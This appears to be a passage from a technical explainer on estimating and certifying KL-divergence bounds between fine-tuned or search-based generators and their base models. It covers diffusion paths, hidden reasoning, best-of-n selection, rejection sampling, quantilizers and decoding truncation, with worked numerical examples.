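Cryptography provides an extreme example. Let P be the uniform distribution over strings of 1,000 random bits, and let Q be the output of a cryptographic generator that expands a random 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits. Q can produce at most 2^128 different strings, so the KL divergence is at least 872 bits, or 604 nats. If the generator is secure, no classifier that anyone could feasibly train will tell the two distributions apart noticeably better than guessing, and an examiner who relies on one will estimate the divergence at close to zero.

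## How can divergence be bounded for generators with hidden random steps?

The developer of a diffusion model or a reasoning model knows more than an examiner who has only the outputs, because at every step the developer's software computes the probabilities from which it samples. But the developer can't add up the probabilities of all the hidden paths that end in the same output.

An upper bound on the KL does not need that sum, thanks to the data processing inequality. With z for the hidden steps and y for the output:

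KL(Q(y)‖P(y)) ≤ KL(Q(z, y)‖P(z, y))

The right-hand side compares complete paths, and the developer can compute a path's log density ratio by adding up the log ratios of its steps. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives the usual training objectives of diffusion models from this inequality.

By the chain rule, the bound exceeds the true output divergence by the average KL divergence between Q's and P's distributions of hidden steps given the output. This gap is zero if Q and P reach each output through the same hidden steps with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities move apart.

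### Diffusion samplers

A diffusion sampler starts from random noise. At each step a neural network computes a mean, and the sampler adds normally distributed noise of a fixed size. Suppose fine-tuning changes the network but not the starting distribution or the noise. From a given state, Q then draws the next state x from a normal distribution with mean μ_Q, and P from one with mean μ_P, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. The log density ratio of x is:

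(‖x − μ_P‖² − ‖x − μ_Q‖²) / 2σ²

When x comes from Q, the first squared distance is larger than the second by ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² on average. Adding up the steps gives:

KL of paths = Σₜ E[‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / 2σₜ²]

where the average is over paths from Q. To estimate it, the developer runs Q's sampler and evaluates the base network at every state along the way.

For example, suppose a sampler takes 50 steps and fine-tuning shifts the mean of each by 0.3 noise standard deviations. Each step adds 0.3²/2 = 0.045 nats to the path bound, for a total of 2.25 nats. The divergence between outputs can be smaller, depending on how the shifts combine. Suppose the sampler starts from a fixed point and adds up its steps. If all the shifts point the same way, the mean output moves by 15 noise standard deviations, the output's standard deviation is about 7.1 in the same units, and the KL between outputs is also 2.25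 nats. If the shifts alternate in direction, they cancel, and the outputs have exactly the base distribution even though the path bound is still 2.25 nats.

The formula also has a continuous form. Let b be the drift, the rate at which the network moves the mean. Over a short time h, the means differ by h(b_Q − b_P) and the noise variance is hσ², so the step adds h‖b_Q − b_P‖²/2σ² nats. As h shrinks, the sum becomes an integral:

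KL of paths = ½ E ∫ ‖b_Q − b_P‖² / σₜ² dt

*Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) derives this from Girsanov's theorem, which gives the density ratio between two distributions of random paths with the same noise but different drifts. The factor is ¼ in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), which matches the formula when σ² is 2. The theorem requires a condition, usually Novikov's, that keeps the drift difference from growing too large.

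*Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) treats this as the standard bound and proves a tighter one. The standard bound can be loose because a drift that swirls points around the centre of a round cloud adds to the path KL without changing the cloud's shape.

However, the bound is exact at the optimum of one important kind of fine-tuning. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) trains generators to maximize a reward minus the path KL. The optimum multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that depends only on the reward of its final output. Given the output, the path has the same distribution as in the base, so the path KL equals the output KL. The bound should be nearly tight for a model trained close to this optimum.

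### Unequal noise

If Q and P add different amounts of noise, the path bound becomes useless as the number of steps grows. If the means agree but Q's noise has a standard deviation 10% higher than P's, each step adds ½(1.21 − 1 − ln 1.21), or 0.0097 nats, per dimension to the path KL. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (Vecer, 2026) gives the general form of this term, which does not shrink as the steps get shorter. In one dimension, the path KL is 0.48 nats with 50 steps, 9.7 nats with 1,000, and infinite in the continuous limit. If the sampler starts from a fixed point and adds up its steps, the KL between the outputs is 0.0097 nats for any number of steps.

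This happens because the noise level can be estimated from a path by adding up the squared jumps, and the estimate becomes exact with infinitely many jumps. Vecer proves that two path distributions with different noise levels then don't overlap at all. *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots* (2024) points out that the KL stays finite with a finite set of time points, but the example shows that it may reflect little more than the number of steps. Vecer replaces the noise term with a transport distance, which measures how far one noise distribution has to move to match the other. The total then stays finite, but it is no longer an upper bound on the KL. A developer who wants a useful path bound can avoid this problem by keeping the noise schedule fixed during fine-tuning.

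### Deterministic flows

Flow models draw random noise at the start and then follow a deterministic path. With no noise along the way, the path formula would divide by zero. But each output now comes from only one starting point, so its density is computable by the change-of-variables formula:

ln Q(y) = ln p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(J) dt

Here x₀ is the starting point, found by tracing y backwards, p₀ is the density of the starting noise, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the flow's velocity. The trace of J, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the rate at which the flow expands volume. Expansion lowers the density, so a one-dimensional flow that doubles every distance lowers the log density by ln 2.

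Computing the trace of J exactly takes roughly one pass of differentiation per dimension, and a 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 dimensions. The usual shortcut estimates the trace in one pass by drawing a random vector ε with entries of +1 or −1 and computing εᵀJε. This multiplies each diagonal entry of J by 1 and each other entry by a random sign, so the off-diagonal terms average to zero. If the rows of J are (1, 2) and (0, 3), the result is 6 or 2 with equal probability, and the average is the true trace, 4.

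The log density depends linearly on the trace, so this randomness adds noise but no bias. The developer can sample outputs from Q, run each one backward through both flows, and average ln Q(y) − ln P(y). Numerical error is a bigger concern, because an error of 0.001 nats per dimension could add up to 197 nats for such an image.

Another option is to put noise back into the sampler. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, fine-tune flow models that control simulated robots. They replace the flow with a ten-step noisy sampler that should have the same output distribution, and estimate its path KL from the base and fine-tuned models' velocities, which training already computes. Their algorithm constrains the model more when the path KL exceeds a chosen budget and less when it is below. With a budget of 0.5 nats, the measured KL differed from the budget by 5% on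 average. The robots succeeded in 68% of attempts across 50 tasks, compared with 46% for the best alternative method. When the researchers instead added an ordinary KL penalty to the training loss, the KL rose well above the budget.

The budget applies to the noisy sampler. A deterministic sampler with the same network has the same output distribution only if the network has learned the right velocities and the steps are very short. The budget also applies to one decision at a time. A later section covers whole episodes in a random environment.

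### Hidden reasoning

For a language model that reasons privately, the path KL covers all the tokens, private and visible, and the developer can estimate it as for any other text. But it may be far higher than the KL between the answer distributions. Suppose the tuned model always opens its reasoning with a phrase that the base uses once in 1,000 times, and the phrase has no effect on the answer. The path KL is then 6.9 nats, although the answers have not changed.

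To get a tighter bound, the developer has to estimate the probability of the answer itself, which is an average over reasoning texts z written by the model:

Q(y) = E[Q(y | z)]

The obvious way to estimate the log probability of y is to sample some reasoning texts, average the probability of y after each, and take the logarithm. The estimate of the probability is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curve flattens as the probability grows, so an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

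Suppose a maintenance plan has probability 0.9 after 10% of the reasoning texts and 0.001 after the rest. Its overall probability is 0.0909, which has a natural logarithm of −2.40. The log-probability of the plan given a single reasoning text is either −0.11 or −6.91, and it averages −6.23 across all the texts.

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln Q(y) − ln P(y), so an upper bound on it requires an upper bound on ln Q and a lower bound on ln P. If the developer underestimates both terms, the estimated KL could be too high or too low.

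The upper bound on ln Q comes from something the developer already has, the reasoning text that actually led to the answer. The developer adds this text to the sample before averaging. It is usually one that made the answer likely, so it pulls the average up. The reciprocal of the new average is an unbiased estimate of 1/Q(y), and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of the average is then too high on average. For the example, where the true value is −2.40:

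| Reasoning texts in the average | All freshly sampled | Including the actual one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.23 | −0.17 |
| 10 | −3.76 | −1.89 |
| 100 | −2.45 | −2.35 |

A hundred texts are enough here because one in ten of them makes the plan likely. If only one in a million did, fresh samples would almost never include one, and the developer would need a way to guess the reasoning from the answer.

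### AIDE

Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, built such guessing into a general algorithm, the auxiliary inference divergence estimator. They wanted to compare fast statistical algorithms with slow, trusted ones, but the method works for other random generators too, if someone can record their hidden steps. Each generator gets a helper that takes an output and guesses the hidden steps behind it. For Q, a guess z has the weight Q(z, y)/r(z), where r(z) is the probability that the helper makes that guess. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Q(y). To bound KL(Q‖P):

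1. Run Q and record the hidden steps and the output y.
2. Let Q's helper make further guesses about the hidden steps. Average the weights of these guesses and of the recorded steps. The logarithm is at least ln Q(y) on average.
3. Let P's helper guess how P could have produced y, and average the weights. The logarithm is at most ln P(y) on average.
4. Subtract the second logarithm from the first, and average the result over many runs.

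AIDE then repeats the procedure with Q and P swapped and adds the two results. The expected value of the sum is an upper bound on KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q). Statisticians often know the weights only up to a constant, which cancels in the sum. Language models give normalized probabilities, so the four steps are enough without the repeat.

The calculation is especially simple for some search programs. Suppose the pumping station's program draws 64 plans from the base and returns one at random, with probability proportional to its score. The hidden steps are the other 63 plans and the winner's position. The helper places the winner at a random position and draws 63 new plans from the base. The weight of the recorded run is P(y) times the winner's score, divided by the average score of the 64 plans. P(y) cancels in the log ratio, so the bound is the average over runs of ln(winner's score / average score),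 which can be computed without knowing any plan's probability. If winners always score five times the average of their batch, the KL is at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

With only the recorded steps for Q and one guess for P, the bound is too high by the sum of the KLs between the helpers' guesses and the true distributions of hidden steps given the output. More guesses can only tighten the bound on average, but as in importance sampling, the number needed grows exponentially with the KL. If a helper's guessing distribution is 10 nats from the true one, each output requires on the order of 22,000 guesses.

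In a regression problem with a known solution, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka found that AIDE overestimated the divergence by an acceptable amount for sequential Monte Carlo (described below), but by too much for Metropolis–Hastings, an algorithm that reaches its output through a long chain of small random changes. The overestimate was too large because the helper could not reconstruct the chain. In another test, a sampler missed one of two peaks in the correct distribution. AIDE detected the missing peak, while a standard diagnostic suggested that the sampler had nearly converged. Private reasoning may be as hard to reconstruct as a Metropolis–Hastings chain, since a short plan gives few clues about the thousand tokens that led to it.

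### Bounds from both sides with sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, study programs that steer a language model towards high-scoring texts. The ideal result is the distribution σ(y) = P(y)φ(y)/Z, where φ(y) is the score and Z is the average score of texts from the base. It follows that:

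KL(σ‖P) = E[ln φ(y)] − ln Z

where the average is over texts from σ. An upper bound on this KL needs a lower bound on ln Z. If φ is 1 for texts that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the KL is simply −ln Z.

Few base texts may pass a strict filter, which makes Z hard to estimate from ordinary samples. Sequential Monte Carlo instead writes K texts in parallel and redirects effort as it goes. After each token, the program does the following:

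1. It weights each partial text by how much the latest token has improved its prospects, as judged by a trained function that predicts the final score.
2. It records the average weight.
3. It draws K partial texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

The product of the recorded averages is an unbiased estimate of Z, so its logarithm is below log Z on average. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues start from one exact sample from σ and keep it through every round of copying. The logarithm of the product is then above log Z on average. The exact sample has the same role as the recorded reasoning text in the earlier example. By the data processing inequality, the gap between the two bounds is also an upper bound on the sum of the KLs in both directions between the program's output distribution and σ.

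Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, with a filter that accepted only stories a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic. Getting one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of base stories, which implies a KL of roughly 12 or 13 nats. Ordinary sampling from the base usually produced no such story and gave no useful lower bound. Sequential Monte Carlo eventually brought the two bounds close together. Also using the trained function to choose the tokens reduced the number of parallel texts needed by orders of magnitude.

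A tight estimate of ln Z also lets us measure the KL divergence between the target σ and any other model whose probabilities can be computed. In one task, models had to write 15 tokens that lead into 10 given ones. For a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the divergence was 19.4 nats from model to target and 14.1 from target to model. For a model trained on exact samples, the values were 13.3 and 4.9.

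Exact samples take no extra work in this task, because the first 15 tokens of any 25-token text sampled from the base are an exact sample given the last 10. For a demanding score, there may be no practical way to draw an exact sample, and this upper bound on ln Z is then unavailable.

### Masked-diffusion language models

A masked-diffusion language model starts with every token masked and fills in the text over several steps. The probability of a text is a sum over all the orders in which the model could have filled it in. Suppose a two-token text has probability 0.5 if the model fills in the left token first and 0.1 if it fills in the right token first, and the model picks the order at random. The true probability is 0.3, with a logarithm of −1.20. The usual training objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), averages the two logarithms instead and gives −1.50. For longer texts, the developer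 estimates the ELBO by masking random tokens of the finished text and scoring the model's predictions for them.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses the ELBO in place of the exact log probability and points to evidence that the two are close in practice. The ELBO is a lower bound, so it is suitable for ln P but not for ln Q.

It can also mislead training. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of bad answers, but pushing down a lower bound does not guarantee that the true probability falls. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, therefore raise a lower bound for answers with above-average rewards and push down an upper bound for the others. They trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, and compared three ways of handling the bad answers. The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three text lengths:

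| Used for bad answers | Sudoku | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 82.4 | 37.4 |
| Upper bound | 86.1 | 36.7 |
| Equal mix of both | 90.0 | 38.4 |

The mix worked best, probably because the upper bound is noisier to estimate. At a length of 256 tokens, it solved 94% of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 67% for the best earlier method.

These bounds are good enough for training but would not support a certificate. Wang and colleagues drop a constant from the upper bound. This doesn't change the gradient, but the value can then fall below the true log probability. They also take the logarithm of a sampled average, which lowers the value further. In these tests, LLaDA works through blocks of 32 tokens and fills in the ones it is most confident about first, so a bound that assumes random order applies to a different sampler. Masking in blocks brings the estimate closer to the real procedure.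 With the upper bound alone, block masking raised the score on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 45.4% to 69.3%.

### From a bound on average to a certificate

The bounds for hidden reasoning, AIDE and sequential Monte Carlo all hold in expectation, so any single estimate may fall on the wrong side. For one output, Markov's inequality implies that an unbiased, non-negative estimate of P(y) has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 100 times the true value. The same argument applies to the estimate of 1/Q(y). The logarithm of each estimate therefore has at most a 1% chance of erring in the unsafe direction by more than 4.6 nats.

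Averaging over outputs is harder. *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference* (Domke, 2021) uses a similar upper bound with hidden variables and notes that confidence intervals are easy to compute because the estimate is a mean of independent runs. But an interval based on the spread of the runs can miss a rare path with a huge log ratio, just as it could miss the memorized plan in the earlier section on certificates. A certificate therefore needs a limit on the tail of the log ratio, derived from how the generator works.

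Divergence is unusually easy to bound for diffusion samplers, because the developer can program the sampler to cap the difference between the two means at each step. With a cap of 0.3 noise standard deviations and 50 steps, half the sum of squared differences is at most 2.25 nats on any path, so the KL is at most 2.25 nats and no sampling is necessary. With a cap of 1 standard deviation, the guaranteed limit is 25 nats, but 10,000 runs can tighten it to the measured average of the half-sum plus 0.38 nats, with 99% confidence. Averaging the log density ratio of each path would not give this bound, because normal noise has no maximum and so the ratio is unbounded.

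For hidden reasoning, the developer needs to set a minimum for the estimate of P(y), since a single value near zero can dominate the average. A regulator also needs to be sure that the recorded reasoning is real. In the maintenance plan example, a company could submit a reasoning text after which the plan has probability 0.001. With one text per answer, the supposed upper bound on ln Q would be −6.91, below the true value of −2.40, and the company's process would seem 4.5 nats closer to the base than it is.

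## Can the way an output was selected bound its divergence?

A search program that only chooses among the base's own outputs has a limit on its divergence built in, and anyone who knows how many outputs it chose from can calculate it. If the program draws n outputs from the base and returns one of them, then for every output y:

Q(y) ≤ nP(y)

The program can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability P(y), so the chance that any of them is y is at most nP(y). The log density ratio is therefore at most ln n, and so are the max-divergence and the KL. For the pumping station's best-of-64 program, the limit is ln 64, or 4.16 nats.

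The limit holds however the program chooses among the draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, define a selection rule as any choice among the draws, which may depend on them in any way. The scores can be wrong or secret, and the person choosing can intend harm. The limit doesn't require computing P(y) or Q(y), so it also covers diffusion models and models with hidden reasoning, as long as each draw runs the whole base process. The draws can be dependent if each one alone has the base distribution.

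The same argument works for sets of outputs. If the base writes a harmful plan once in a million outputs, best-of-64 does so at most 64 times in a million. The protection is weak for common harms. With n independent draws, a set with base probability p can reach probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 64, this is the 47% from the first section.

### When the number of draws varies

Many programs keep drawing until they find something good enough. Let K be the number of draws in a run. The program makes a k-th draw with probability Pr[K ≥ k], and that draw lands in a set A with probability P(A), whatever came before. Adding up over k gives the expected number of draws that land in A:

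Σₖ Pr[K ≥ k] P(A) = E[K] P(A)

If a program makes K independent draws from the base distribution and returns one of them, the chance that it returns something in a set A is at most the expected number of draws in A. By Wald's identity, that number is E[K] times the base probability of A, so the max-divergence of the output distribution from the base is at most ln E[K]. This requires the program to decide whether to make each draw before seeing it. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (Goc and Flamich, 2024) proves the bound for programs that return their last draw, and the same reasoning covers programs that return an earlier one.

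The average E[K] may be hard to estimate. A program that usually draws once, but draws a million times in one run out of 10,000, has an average of about 101, and a sample of its logs could easily miss that run. A hard cap on the number of draws solves this problem. If the program never draws more than 1,000 times and 10,000 logged runs average 20 draws, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true average is below 35.2 with 99% confidence, so the max-divergence is at most 3.56 nats. The average has to be bounded for each prompt separately, because a rare harm may be concentrated on the prompts that need the most retries.

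By the same theorem, making any output R times more likely takes at least R draws on average, so moving far from the base by selection takes many draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calculates that best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach a KL of 10 nats, a level reinforcement learning had reached in tasks such as summarization.

### The tighter limit on KL

For a fixed number of independent draws, the KL has a lower limit than ln n. Give each base output a percentile u by score, so that base draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The base density is 1, and the KL is:

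∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that the second integral equals −1/n. For n = 64 the result is 3.17 nats, or 4.58 bits.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses an equivalent argument. A map turns percentiles back into outputs, so by the data processing inequality the KL between the output distributions can't be higher than the KL between their percentiles. The two are equal if the scores are continuous and no two outputs share a score.

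No other way of choosing among n independent draws can exceed this limit. As the previous formula showed, no rule can give a set with base probability p more than 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Best-of-n with continuous scores reaches that maximum for every top fraction of the base at once, so no rule can concentrate probability more. For the same reason, the limits that Mroueh derives for best-of-n under other divergences apply to any rule:

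| Divergence | Limit | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P), nats | ln n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| Rényi, order 2, nats | ln[n²/(2n−1)] | 0.83 | 3.47 |
| Max-divergence, nats | ln n | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| Chi-square | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 31.3 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| KL(P‖Q), nats | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 58.8 |

KL(P‖Q) grows so fast because best-of-64 almost never returns a plan from the lower half of the base.

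### How far below the limit is the true KL?

OpenAI gave ln n − (n − 1)/n as an exact formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution when no single output has positive probability. Many later papers applied it to language models as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for text it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

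The formula is nearly exact if every output is rare and has its own score. Beirami and colleagues show that it is then too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the largest base probability of any output. For 64 plans, each with a base probability of at most one in a million, that limit is 0.008 nats. Ties can make the gap much larger. If the scorer only marks plans as pass or fail, half of them pass, and the program picks a passing plan at random, the KL is again about 0.69 nats, however rare each plan is.

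Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses only the base probability ε of the returned output:

(1−ε)ⁿ [ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] ln{[1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε}

Averaged over many runs, the new estimator equals the old formula when ε is tiny and approaches ln 2 in the two-answer example. Experiments with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model used four hand-picked prompts and scored answers by either the model's own log probability or brevity. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already too high at about 20 draws, while the new estimator stayed close to a tighter, separately computed limit.

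The estimate can vary a lot between runs. In one example, the best of five outputs has a base probability of one in 10,000. At n = 1,000, the program rarely finds it and the KL is 1.8 nats, but by n = 100,000 the KL rises to 9.2 nats.

Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimator's average is never below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture. For a certificate, an operator can use a simpler quantity, ln{[1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε}, whose average they did prove is never below the true KL. This quantity lies between 0 and ln n, so with n = 64 and 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of only 0.20 nats at 99% confidence. When every output is rare, the quantity is close to ln n, and the old formula gives a tighter limit.

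### Rejection sampling

A program that draws until a plan passes a fixed test returns a sample from the base distribution restricted to passing plans. If a fraction a of base plans pass, the average number of draws, E[K], is 1/a. The KL and max-divergence both equal ln(1/a), as in the earlier example of a strict filter, so the upper bound ln E[K] is attained. The tighter bound for a fixed n therefore doesn't apply to programs that average n draws.

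The operator can estimate the KL from the number of draws M in each run. Beirami and colleagues prove that the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/a). The estimate is 0 for a run that succeeds on its first draw and 1.83 for a run that takes four draws. When the pass rate is low, the standard deviation is about 1.3 nats regardless of the exact rate, so averaging 1,000 runs gives a typical error of 0.04 nats. If pass rates differ between prompts, one run per prompt is enough to estimate the average KL. Taking the logarithm of the overall average number of draws would overestimate it.

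At the same KL as best-of-64, rejection sampling needs only 24 draws on average. Its output beats a new draw from the base distribution 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64 (assuming no ties).

If acceptance is random, ln(1/a) is only an upper limit on the KL. Von Neumann's original method, which Block and Polyanskiy analyse, can turn the base into any target distribution whose density ratio to the base never exceeds some number M. It accepts each output with probability equal to its ratio divided by M. Imitating the bypass-favouring process of the first section requires an M of 50. The method then accepts every bypass, 1.2% of repairs and 0.8% of replacements, or 2% of all plans. The limit is ln 50, or 3.91 nats, while the actual KL is 1.62 nats.

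*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) explains that setting M too low saves draws but changes the result. With M at 10, bypasses make up 17% of accepted plans instead of 50%. The ln(1/a) bound still holds for what the program returns, because it depends only on the share of draws accepted.

### Quantilizers and randomized choice

A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base, ranked by score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal to use quantilizers in place of AI systems that always take the highest-scoring action. Such systems may find a strange action that scores well only because the score leaves something out. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does,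 so the max-divergence is at most ln(1/q).

It follows that for any cost that is never negative, known or unknown, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times when q is 0.1. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds if ordinary actions often have large hidden costs offset by equally large hidden benefits, because a quantilizer with q at 0.1 can multiply the costs by ten and lose the benefits.

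Randomizing the choice can also lower the limit for a given number of draws. A program that picks at random among the ten best of 640 plans can raise a plan's probability at most 64-fold, rather than 640-fold, because no draw has more than a one-in-ten chance of selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a rule that picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(1/λ), however many candidates there are. With λ at 0.5, the max-divergence stays below 2 nats. But a regulator who relies on this has to check the rule and the scores as well as the number of draws.

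### Selecting at every step

A program can also select while it writes. It might generate four versions of the next step, keep the best, and continue from there. Each choice can multiply the probability of a step by up to four, and these factors multiply over the whole plan. For a plan of 50 steps, selecting at every step generates as many tokens as drawing four whole plans, but the limits are very different:

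| When the program picks the best of four | Limit on max-divergence, nats | Limit on KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Once, among whole plans | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| After every 10 steps | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| After every step | 69.3 | 31.8 |

The KL limits follow from a theorem by Beirami and colleagues that multiplies the best-of-n formula by the expected number of selections. The limits on max-divergence also apply to a tree search that generates four continuations of each surviving partial plan.

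These large limits reflect a real effect. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each of which opens or closes a valve. The base picks either setting with equal probability, and the scorer rates one setting higher at each step. Best-of-4 at each step picks the higher-rated setting 94% of the time, so no single step looks unusual. But 4% of the program's plans are the one sequence with all 50 higher-rated settings, which the base would write about once in 10¹⁵ plans. The max-divergence is 31.4 nats and the KL divergence is 23 nats. Best-of-4 over whole plans could raise the probability of that sequence to at most four in 10¹⁵.

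Stepwise selection is popular for the same reason. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth as many candidates. Anyone auditing such a program has to count selections as well as candidates. They can infer little from a limit on each step about harms that come from a combination of steps.

### Where counting draws fails

The limits hold only if every draw comes from the base. A program that shows the model its first plan and asks for a better one draws the second plan from a different distribution. If the feedback includes a requirement that the pump keep running, bypasses might rise from 1% of first drafts to 90% of second drafts, even though counting two draws would suggest a limit of 2%. The program can use earlier drafts to decide whether to draw again, but the limits fail if those drafts change the distribution it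 draws from. The operator could instead define the base as the whole drafting process, with its feedback but no selection. That restores the limit, but people can infer little about this new base from their experience with ordinary plans.

Rewriting the prompt can cause the same failure with a single draw. If a program replaces prompt x with a fixed prompt x′ and picks one of n answers, the KL from the base's answers to x is at most

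ln n − (n − 1)/n + E[ln P(y|x′)/P(y|x)]

where the average is over the returned answers. The operator can estimate the last term from token probabilities, but it has no limit in advance.

Instead of drawing candidates, gradient-based search repeatedly adjusts the words of a text, or the starting noise of a diffusion model, in whichever direction raises the score. After 100 adjustments, the result may be one the base would practically never produce, so the number of adjustments doesn't bound the divergence.

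Unrecorded retries are a simpler problem. If an engineer runs a best-of-4 program 100 times and sends the customer the best result, the number of draws is 400, and the limit on max-divergence is 5.99 nats instead of the 1.39 nats for a single run. Plans that a filter discards before scoring also count as draws. A regulator therefore needs evidence of how many draws the company made. A later section on cryptographic proofs discusses this evidence.

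Finally, developers often train a new model on the selected outputs so that they don't have to draw many candidates for every answer. The trained model only imitates the selection, and it can give a high probability to outputs that the base would almost never produce. Carey notes that the quantilizer guarantee applies to the ideal distribution, not to a network trained to approximate it. In Carey's tests, trained quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on a pinball game, the only one of the three tasks with a theoretical guarantee. Even perfect imitation would not keep the divergence low if the developer repeated the process. Ten rounds of best-of-4, each starting from the model trained in the previous round, allow a max-divergence of up to 13.9 nats.

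A trained model and a selection program with the same KL can carry different risks. At 3.17 nats, best-of-64 cannot make any output more than 64 times likelier than it was under the base distribution, while a trained model has no such limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that when developers optimize an imperfect score, a more trusted score changes differently with KL under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning. For a trained model, the developer still has to use token probabilities to estimate the divergence.

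## When is KL divergence infinite, and what can be reported instead?

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. KL(Q‖P) is infinite as soon as Q can produce one output outside P's support, however rarely, because the density ratio then has a zero in the denominator. Language models rarely cause this by themselves, since they compute a positive probability for every token in the vocabulary. The zeros come from the decoder, the software that turns those probabilities into a choice of token. Four decoding rules are common:

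- Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.
- Grammar-constrained decoding removes every token that cannot lead to a valid output, such as a well-formed database query.

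The last three rules set the probability of the removed tokens to zero and rescale the rest. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes min-p sampling, which keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability.

Suppose again that each maintenance plan is a single token, and the base model gives repair, replace and bypass probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The decoder changes them as follows:

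| Decoder | Repair | Replace | Bypass | KL from full model, nats | KL of full model from this decoder, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.0002 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.469 | 0.464 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.039 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.010 | infinite |
| Top-k 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

Truncation multiplies the probability of every surviving token by the same factor, 1 divided by the total probability kept. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the probability, so KL(truncated ‖ full) is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats per token. KL(full ‖ truncated) is infinite because the full model gives some probability to tokens that the truncated model never produces.

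Over 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence of top-p sampling at 0.9 from the base distribution can reach 105 nats. It is usually lower, because the most likely token often has nearly all the probability. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measured an average kept probability of 0.99 when a small model answered mathematics questions with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. That comes to about 10 nats per 1,000 tokens.

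*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that truncation removes a much larger share of whole texts than of tokens. If the cut keeps exactly 90% of the probability at every step, only one in 38,000 of the full model's 100-token texts remains possible. A single step that the truncated model cannot take makes the density ratio of the whole text undefined. The full model can still write everything the truncated one can, so Chen and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that one such step makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they share no outputs.

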